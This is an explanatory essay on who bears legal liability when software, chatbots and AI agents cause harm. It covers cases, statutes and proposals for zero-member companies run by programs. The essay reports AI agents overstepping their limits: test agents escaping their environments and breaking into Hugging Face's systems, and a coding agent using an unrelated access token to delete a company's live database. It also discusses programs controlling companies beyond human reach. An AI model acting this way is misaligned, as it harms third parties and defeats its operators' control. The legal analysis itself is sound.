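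Hiler blamed technical shortcomings. In *FTC Nails Xanga With Record Fine*, a news report on the settlement, he explains that users could claim to be thirteen when they registered and later enter a younger age on their profiles. Birth dates were also unreliable, because some adults entered their wedding date or their pet's birthday. A person reading the diaries could usually have told these adults from children, but the software relied on the date. A year before the settlement, Flor had described Xanga as able to run without employees. After it, Xanga said it was hiring a former cybercrime prosecutor as chief safety officer and more staff to delete illegal accounts.

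### Harmful posts and misleading emails

Suppose a user of YesNoMaybe.com had falsely accused a classmate of theft, giving her full name, and other pupils had started to harass her. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The classmate could sue the person who wrote the message, but she would have very little chance against Mental Systems. Section 230 also protects websites that remove offensive material in good faith, so the company could have hired a moderator without losing its immunity, but the law did not require it to.

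Courts have applied this immunity even when the complaint is about safety. In *Doe v. MySpace, Inc.* (2008), a nineteen-year-old man had assaulted a girl he met through the social network MySpace. Her family argued that MySpace was negligent for not verifying her age when she registered. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected the company. The ruling came several years after Flor's papers, but the same argument would have helped Mental Systems against a similar claim. PolicyRisk's *§230 Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material* shows that the provision was still in the US Code in September 2026.

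The immunity does not cover material that a website creates itself. The compatibility reports and the emails with missing explanations came from the site's own program, so Mental Systems could not have blamed its users for them. The FTC could also act against unfair or deceptive business practices regardless of the age of the people affected. Holding back an explanation until a friend visits a website is a mild trick, and the agency probably would not have pursued it. If it had, the responsibility would have been fairly clear, because this program followed fixed instructions, unlike the AI agents that later managed shops. *Adapting a social process for business purposes through technology mediation* (Flor, 2005) also presents the mechanism as a deliberate adaptation of gossip for advertising.

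### Complaints with nobody to read them

The classmate would first have had difficulty finding the person who accused her. Flor lists anonymity among the attractions of asking for advice online. Mental Systems held users' email addresses, and Flor and colleagues used internet addresses to place two users in Virginia and Kansas, so the company's records might have identified the accuser. But the accuser might well have been fourteen and unable to pay damages.

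She would probably have cared more about getting the message removed. Flor could have deleted it, or added a button for reporting abuse and had the software hide a message after several complaints. He describes no moderators, reporting button or complaints procedure. He judges the business by its profit and its growth in users, and a site can do well on both while ignoring the people its users harm.

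Flor also does not discuss who was responsible for the site, although his description of these businesses implies that someone owned them. *The architecture of the symbol engine in a programmable autonomous business* (Flor, 2004) calls such a business a software agent that gathers customers and income "for entrepreneurs". The software had taken over much of the management, but Mental Systems could still change or close the site, so a regulator would have had a company to pursue over the children's data or the emails. A parent who only wanted a message taken down would have needed someone at that company to read the request, and Flor does not mention anyone with that job.

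## Who answers for a company's software under existing law

No person at Mental Systems wrote the emails that YesNoMaybe.com sent to its users' friends, but the company could not have blamed its program for them. Courts generally treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Contracts made through the program bind the business, and anyone the program harms can sue the business. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that this principle "is not in serious dispute". That is true of most contracts and many dealings with customers, but less true when software harms a stranger in a way nobody expected or does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

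### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Under it, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that can start or answer a transaction without a person's review, so the term covers simple ordering scripts as well as AI. In their official comments, the drafters call such a program a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to fit these into the definition.

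The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, has a similar rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the rule applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So a shop would not normally have to honour an order that a thief's program placed through the shop's account.

The shop has to honour its own program's orders, including foolish ones. Suppose its purchasing agent orders 400 heaters instead of 40, and the supplier's program accepts. The Uniform Act's special rule for errors protects an individual who presses the wrong key while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. It would not help the shop, whose own program made the error. The shop would have to rely on the general law of mistake, under which a court may release one party from a contract if the other knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. When two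 programs make the contract, it is hard to establish whether the other party knew.

### A price 250 times too high

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied about 98% of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and the offers on the exchange thinned out. Quoine's platform then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best price available.

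That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran with little human attention. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum because he knew it would stop working without prices to start from. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In thirteen trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 Ethereum, worth roughly 12 Bitcoin, for 3,092 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

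Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and the majority held that in such cases a court should look at what the programmer knew. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events and thought a sale at that price unlikely. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

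The majority also took into account anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trade. If Boonen had noticed the breakdown on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost. This gives a business a reason not to monitor its software, just as the US children's privacy rule gave websites a reason not to read their users' messages. The court said that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge, but it did not have to decide whether that covers an owner who arranges for nobody to monitor the software.

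One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether anyone who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen plainly had, since he emailed Quoine the next morning to report a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and would have let Quoine undo the trades because it could still do so without harming anyone else who had relied on them.

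Mance's test looks better suited to a business run by a language model. No programmer chooses the prices such a model sets. Its developer did not train it for that particular business, and the owner may have told it only to make a profit, so there may be no relevant state of mind to examine. The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have minds of their own. However, Mance's approach makes contracts less certain, because a trader could not rely on a very good price until a person on the other side had seen it.

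### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Businesses have also failed to avoid liability by blaming software for misleading a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

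In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal applied the existing rules on careless misstatements and found the airline itself at fault.

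California has since banned a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Section 1714.46, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The state Assembly approved the bill 78 to 0 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and it became law on 13 October 2025. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, explains that she had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

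The statute bars only one argument, so a defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far someone else was at fault. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the ban as narrow for this reason. The plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant breached an existing duty, usually the duty of ordinary care.

Suppose an AI agent runs the heater shop, files the manufacturer's fire warning as advertising, and keeps selling the dangerous batch. A customer is burned and claims that the owner was negligent. In California the owner cannot defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But she can say that it had handled two hundred earlier safety notices correctly and that she had no reason to expect this error. The customer would answer that nobody should leave fire warnings to software without checking.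 The statute does not settle that dispute, and a defendant who cannot blame the agent's autonomy may be able to make much the same point by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Regulators and product liability

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also rejected the idea that an agent can take the blame. In a speech on 25 September 2026, reported by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because it might shield the companies that caused the harm. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" He wants investigators to rely on audit trails, the records of who gave an agent its task and what permissions it had. The agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI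 models, over incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

Ferguson's comparison works for an agent that follows instructions, but the agents that worry people do things nobody told them to do. His record also leaves some doubt about how far up the supply chain he would enforce the law. In 2024 he opposed a settlement that penalised Rytr for making a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, and the FTC later cancelled the settlement. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he told lawmakers the FTC should use its existing powers but should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator".

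The European Union has gone further in holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A maker that still controls the software after the sale, for instance through updates, can also be liable for defects that appear later. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

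The directive would do little for many customers of an autonomous business. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not cover Moffatt's purely financial loss. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, and a shop does not become the manufacturer of an AI system by using one. An agent that misfiles one warning in two hundred may also not count as defective. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over negligent uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

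### Careless clerks and careless programs

Treating software as a tool can leave a victim worse off than if a person had done the work. When a human clerk carelessly misreads a fire warning about a heater, the shop normally has to compensate the customer, however well the owner trained and supervised the clerk. A tool cannot be careless, so if a program misreads the warning, the customer may have to show that a person was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it (apart from any claim over the heater itself). A business could then reduce its liability by replacing its clerk with software.

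Courts could avoid this result by applying the employer's rule to software by analogy, and Baker McKenzie thinks the principles of agency law support this. Li cites an essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who reason that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies in the position of principal. Few courts have yet had to choose between these approaches in a case where everyone involved had been careful.

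What counts as foreseeable also changes as similar incidents occur. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's computers could claim not to have known it might happen. After three or four such incidents, he says, a company cannot call the next one a surprise. This is a strong argument in a negligence case, where it may be enough that the general risk was foreseeable. It would help less with a new kind of harm, whose first victim might go uncompensated.

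### Crimes without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intent or knowledge. A US company can be guilty of such a crime if an employee commits it on the job, at least partly to benefit the company, because courts can attribute the employee's state of mind to the company. A software agent that replaces the employee has no state of mind that the law recognises, so courts may have nothing to attribute to the company.

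In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that reports of the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

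The main federal hacking law, however, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the law as it stands. Kajunju thinks that a company that has had several such incidents has the necessary knowledge. But a criminal court may well require proof that the company knew this particular agent was breaking into this particular computer, not just that agents sometimes break into computers.

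Civil claims are easier to bring. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The nonprofit wants a court order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and asks for no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Errands that nobody understands

Through the website RentAHuman, an agent can involve people in a wrong without any of them knowing. Agents use the site to hire people for physical tasks, such as checking that a shop exists at a certain address or watering a tree that looks dry. The platform said more than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks of its launch. In JURIST's commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer who joined the site asks who the other party to the contract is when an agent hires someone. It could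 be the agent's developer, the company whose account the agent uses, or the platform.

The rules on electronic agents suggest who must pay the worker. If a company connected an agent to its account and authorised it to hire people, the agent's contracts should bind that company, unless the site's terms provide otherwise. Payment runs through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which should help the worker find the account holder.

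Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. In JURIST's example, a user tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its user have the combined information.

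A user who deliberately stalks someone through workers who don't know what they are doing is generally as guilty as one who acts alone. But suppose a furniture company only tells its agent to recover $900 from a customer who has stopped answering the phone, and the agent chooses the errands itself. The workers knew too little to be guilty, and the manager neither intended nor knew about the surveillance. The customer could still sue the company, and might argue that spying is a foreseeable result of telling an agent to recover the money without limiting how. But he would first have to discover that the three strangers were connected, which he could probably learn only from the agent's log.

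### Several companies behind one agent

The furniture company may also point to the firm that developed the agent. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real case with several possible defendants. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a problem with its login details. It then came across an access token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to delete the company's live database.

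Anthropic trained the model, Cursor turned it into a coding agent, PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system accepted the command. A car rental firm that lost bookings could most easily sue PocketOS, because the two had a contract. PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from the others, but software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract. California's statute bars each of these companies from arguing that the AI acted alone, but they can still argue that another company was more to blame.

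Courts have started to allow claims against developers. In 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. Li reads the ruling to mean that both the employer and Workday could be directly liable. In a case that Baker McKenzie describes, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that shopped through customers' accounts. The developer argued that the customers had given permission, but the court doubted that this was enough without the marketplace's permission. It ordered the developer to stop the agent. The order is on hold during an appeal.

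### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law will work better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and called this the best way to guarantee safety. Ferguson would consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection law proved inadequate, and warns against letting the leading AI companies design their own regulation. Another reason for patience is that general rules adapt to new facts, as when the Canadian tribunal decided Moffatt's case without any statute on chatbots.

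Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. He warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Ohm accepts that negligence, product liability and consumer protection claims may work in some cases, but expects years of confusing decisions. He urges Congress to consider strict liability, which does not depend on fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

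A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, the bill's test for developers is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

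The two sides are partly talking about different cases. Existing law works well when a customer loses money through a business's chatbot, but poorly when an agent harms a stranger in a new way. The defenders of existing law also overstate how clearly it identifies who should pay. Bessent says the creators are liable, but under the rule that software is a tool, the first candidate is the business that uses it. Strict liability would spare victims from proving that the harm was foreseeable, but lawmakers would still have to choose between holding the developer or the business liable. That choice is difficult because the developer cannot see what each business does with its model, and the business cannot see how the model works.

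### A defendant who can pay

Every version of the rule works only if there is a legal person behind the software with enough money to pay. Air Canada could easily afford C$812. If the furniture company is an LLC with $2,000 in the bank, limited liability will normally keep its customer from collecting more than that.

Insurance could fill the gap, but Li explains that insurers have trouble pricing the risk because agents leave sparse records and can behave differently in the same situation. An agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and it was hard to work out why. Many businesses can legally trade without liability insurance, so an owner who finds the premium too high may not buy it.

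The victim's best remaining option may then be to sue the person who put the agent to work with too little supervision. Such a person is more likely to exist under some company forms than others. The A-corp, a proposed form for businesses with AI managers, would keep human owners, but some lawyers believe an LLC can continue with no human members.

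## The zero-member company: giving software control of a legal entity

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a computer program could serve as a trustee, that is, hold and manage property for someone else's benefit. In the simple trusts he had in mind, the trustee would invest in publicly traded securities, pay out the income, and follow fixed instructions when, for example, a beneficiary died.

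He imagined the change happening gradually. At first a program buys the securities, sends the payments and prepares the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later, people who set up trusts start ordering their trustees to follow the program's investment advice, because trusts whose trustees overrule it tend to do worse. One trustee can then look after thousands of trusts, and does little except sign papers and deal with lawsuits. Eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

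One objection is that nobody could hold the program responsible. A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, but a program has no money of its own. Solum answered that it could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. He accepted that insurers might not cover deliberate wrongdoing and that a program cannot go to jail, but the program he imagined could not steal, so it did not need to be deterred. This answer suits the software of 1992 better than today's agents. Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other programs.

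Solum also worried about the program's judgment. He pictured a trust that required its trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After the revolution, the program would keep buying them at bargain prices. The trust could provide for a human to take over when circumstances change, but the program would first have to detect the change.

Solum's program could become a trustee only if the law recognised it as one. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this requirement in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). The program would remain property but would control a company, which is already a legal person.

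### How the founder leaves

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A person, the founder, forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property in the program, to the LLC.
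4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The second step resembles existing practice. Operating agreements already give legal effect to calculations that no person follows in detail, such as a complicated formula for dividing profits. A court only needs to be able to establish what the program decided.

After the fourth step, the LLC is still a legal person, but nobody inside it can overrule the program. The program can be simple. Bayern's example in 2014 was a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and refill them. The program would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer in advance.

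### Ninety days without a member

Most of the legal argument concerns the founder's withdrawal. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that this is only a default rule, which applies unless the operating agreement replaces it. The Act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change includes a court's power to dissolve a company but not the 90-day limit. A founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members. New York's statute gives a memberless company 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, and Virginia's sets no default limit.

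The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in a series of blog posts and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). By Bayern's account, Scherer relies mainly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also argues that the uniform act requires members or managers to run the company, and that courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way that produced such an absurd result.

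Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute expressly lets an LLC exist for a time without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any LLC that is not manager-managed, which does not establish whether the company must have members. Some states even allow people to form an LLC before it has members. Lawyers use this to create "shelf" companies, which they keep in reserve until a client needs one.

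The wording of these rules supports Bayern's argument, but their purpose supports it less. A shelf company lacks members only until its first one joins, and a grace period gives heirs time to step in when a sole owner dies. Bayern would use a rule meant for temporary gaps in membership to create a company that permanently has no members. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agrees with Bayern that software can control a company but calls his reading of these statutes "questionable".

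Bayern also doubts that a court would get the chance to intervene early. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and go to court. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or what the court should do. It would probably not return the house to the seller and also let her keep the price. Even if the court held that the LLC had dissolved, the company would continue to exist while someone settled its affairs, which can take years.

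Someone injured by the company would have a much better reason to sue than an offended neighbour, but she would gain little by proving that the company needed a member. If the court held that the LLC had dissolved, she could still collect only from its assets. If it held that the founder had never validly left, limited liability would still protect the founder from the company's debts. A member would be more useful to her before the injury, because a member could change what the company was doing.

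### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second route avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the program in charge. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member.

This version has met less resistance. Scherer wrote that he saw no provision that would obviously prevent it, and LoPucki thinks it probably works in all or nearly all US states. Corporate law restricts similar arrangements by barring a company from voting shares in its parent, so that directors cannot use a subsidiary to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes typically contain no such rule, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their agreements already determine who decides. The founder could also form them in different states, making the arrangement harder for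 an investigator to uncover.

Bayern also suggests an arrangement for anyone who insists on human members. The founder recruits 1,000 strangers and pays each a small sum to become a member. Any new decision needs the consent of 990 members. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote no on everything, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes. Bayern asks how this company differs from one with no members.

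One small difference is that, under many LLC statutes, any one of the thousand members could ask a court to dissolve the company because its members are deadlocked. But courts rarely agree, and the founder could pay the members to promise not to ask. Bayern is right that a rule requiring every LLC to have a human member would achieve little by itself. Lawmakers who wanted a human in charge would have to require a human member or manager with the power to stop the program, and forbid operating agreements from removing that power.

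### Company forms in Europe

Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, looked for similar openings in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found fewer.

A German limited company, or GmbH, needs at least one member when it is formed but can later be left with none, for example if its sole member dies and leaves the shares to the company. German lawyers have argued about such companies since 1915, and most think the companies can exist only for a transitional period before they dissolve. A common objection to letting them continue is that nobody would be left to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues point out that software could now do so. But German law requires a GmbH's directors to be human. Members can owe the company compensation if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, leave its management to a person who may not serve as a director.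 It is unclear whether a court would extend this rule to software.

A Swiss foundation never has members. It would suit a program that maintained a public archive, for example, but it must have a board of human trustees, and a public authority supervises it permanently. The directors of an ordinary Swiss company could let a program run the business, but the courts might hold them liable for its decisions as if the decisions were their own.

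A UK company must have at least one human director. A limited liability partnership needs no directors, and its two members can both be companies. If both members left at the same moment, no rule would automatically end the partnership, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because nobody would be left to sign its accounts. Bayern and colleagues think the partnership would be more secure if two corporate members stayed and adopted the program's decisions as their own. If those members were UK companies, each would need a human director, so someone harmed by the program could still find a person behind it. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over any of these UK arrangements.

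### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that a program controls without human participation. An entity does not count if a person can still modify the program. He believes that people can create algorithmic entities under existing law, and that these entities would be dangerous.

A program can already do a great deal of damage without a company, for instance by encrypting people's files and collecting a ransom in bitcoin. But it would have trouble spending the money, because it could not open a bank account, lease a building or sue a supplier. A false human identity might help for a while, but creating one is a crime, and somebody may eventually ask to meet the person. A company gives the program a lawful identity and can send a different employee to each meeting without raising suspicion.

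Bayern saw little extra risk in this, since a program can already do almost anything a company can if one person is willing to help it. LoPucki replies that needing a helper constrains the program, because nearly everyone has a limit to what they will do for a business, and people fear prison and the disapproval of their friends. Programs are also much easier to copy than people. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. If a program set up a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

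He suggests that people might create such companies for several reasons, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and avoiding liability. To avoid liability, a founder could tell a program to maximise profit, let it choose the methods, and give up control. If the program later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder had intended it, although they might still have a case that launching the program was reckless. The founder could also be a company that dissolved once the new business was running. A victim who wanted to argue that the founder had been careless would then have to find the people behind the dissolved company.

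LoPucki also tested whether a corporation, unlike an LLC, must have a board of human directors, as many lawyers believed. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the corporation's certificate. LoPucki filed a certificate for BA 230 Corporation stating that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The state's filing office granted the charter, but a court might still have objected if anyone had challenged the company. The test also put an LLC, rather than a program, in charge of the corporation.

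His claim that such companies cannot be deterred goes too far. A program that pursues profit has a reason to avoid anything that costs it money, including damages. Arbel (2026) relies on this in proposing the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. But damages deter a company only if it has enough to lose.

### A company with $10,000

Suppose a company has $10,000 and runs a 5% risk of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such companies, is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 5% of $10,000, or $500, and other people bear the remaining $49,500.

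Now suppose that a $5,000 precaution would remove the risk completely. It would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm. A company that cares only about its own money will not buy it, because it would be spending $5,000 to save $500. In general, such a company buys a precaution that costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of a harm *H* only if

$$c < p \times \min(A, H)$$

where *A* is the company's assets. With these numbers, the company needs more than $100,000 before the precaution is worth buying.

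Stricter liability rules would not help here, because the calculation already assumes that the victims always win in court and collect everything the company has. Even if lawmakers spared victims from having to prove fault, as some members of Congress want to do for harm by AI agents, the company's expected loss would still be $500.

A human owner can have the same incentive, but limited liability does not protect her from claims over her own wrongdoing. Suppose she has $200,000 in savings and knows a court would hold her personally at fault for ignoring the risk. She and her company together have $210,000 to lose, so their expected loss is $10,500, and the $5,000 precaution is worth buying. Once she withdraws and leaves the decision to a program, that reason for buying it disappears, although she may still be liable for how she set the program up. She could instruct the program to buy every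 sensible precaution, but a founder who left to avoid liability has little reason to.

Profits would not necessarily solve the problem either. LoPucki notes that a founder could program the company to pay out its surplus to the founder or anyone else. The company could earn millions over the years and never have much more than $10,000 in the bank.

Lawmakers could require such companies to hold more capital or buy insurance. The table compares the results, leaving out the insurer's own costs and profit.

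| What the company has | Expected cost of running the risk | Does it buy the $5,000 precaution? | What victims of a $1 million accident receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | No | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | It makes no difference to the company | $100,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | Yes | $1 million |
| $10,000 and $1 million of insurance | $50,000 premium | Yes, if this lowers the premium | $1 million |

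Requiring capital is the simpler remedy, but it is expensive. A $1 million requirement would keep out harmless businesses, such as an automated newsletter, along with dangerous ones. A lower requirement might be enough to make the company buy this precaution but still leave victims of some other accident far short of full compensation. The law would also have to stop the company from paying the money back out.

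Insurance requires much less money in advance. The company in the example could not afford a $50,000 premium, so it would have to buy the precaution and show the insurer that it had done so, or close. The insurer would then do some of the supervision that a human owner might have done. This works only if the insurer can tell a careful program from a careless one. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and the $5,000 the careful company spent won't lower its premium. Insurers already have trouble pricing the risks of AI agents, and as Solum noted in 1992, they may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, in which case the victim would still depend on the company's own money.

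Either requirement needs enforcement, but if a state revokes the company's charter, the program may form another company the same day. Regulating the businesses that the program depends on would probably be more effective. For example, the state could forbid banks to open accounts for companies that lack proof of insurance.

### Software that has lost its owner

The founder of a zero-member company leaves on purpose, but Frank Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) also considers programs that lose their owners in other ways. He imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the internet, emails them to subscribers and collects their payments. If all records of its owner disappeared, it could go on publishing. Nobody would pay tax on the income, so it could undercut newsletters whose owners do, and a subscriber with a complaint would have nobody to sue.

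A program might also create a second program without being told to. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns the second program. Fagan disagrees and would apply two old rules of property law. If people can trace a program to its maker, the maker should own it, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The maker then has a reason to invest in the program, and Fagan thinks courts could also hold the maker strictly liable for what the program does.

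If nobody can trace the program, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it is running. A program on a firm's private server would belong to that firm. One on a large commercial cloud service would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access to it, much as a wild animal belongs to the person who catches it. The law against unauthorised access to computers would have to change to permit this. For programs that commit fraud or break into computers, he proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever captures or destroys them.

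These rules would put many stray programs back under someone's control, but they would do less for people a program had already harmed. Someone might claim a profitable newsletter, but few people would claim a program if they also had to pay the $1 million its victims were owed. If the new owner did not have to pay, the victims would gain nothing from the capture. A bounty gives people a reason to stop a harmful program but does not compensate its past victims.

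Fagan's rules also fit the zero-member LLC badly. The company has no owner, but it owns the program because the founder transferred it to the LLC, so a stranger who seized the program would be taking the company's property. Fagan thinks the law probably prohibits companies without human managers or owners, and he says it is uncertain whether a memberless LLC could last beyond the 90-day limit. But he also notes, as Bayern does, that the uniform act does not list that limit among its mandatory rules.

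The debate has so far relied on invented companies, such as the vending-machine network and the robot's LLC, and none of these writers identifies a real zero-member company controlled by a program. Fagan writes that "no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion", because nobody can fully program for changing circumstances in advance. Still, such a company could exist unnoticed. A vending-machine customer would have no reason to suspect that a program controlled the company. Operating agreements are private, and when LoPucki wrote in 2018, most states did not ask who owned or controlled the companies they registered.

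## The DAO and Ooki DAO: organisations run by blockchain code

A zero-member company still needs a founder to register it with a state. Since 2013, programmers have tried to build businesses that skip this step and consist of programs on a blockchain. Some of these businesses exist, unlike Bayern's hypothetical vending-machine network. They have held large sums and lost some of the money, and US courts have begun to decide whether anyone must compensate the victims.

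### Automating the managers first

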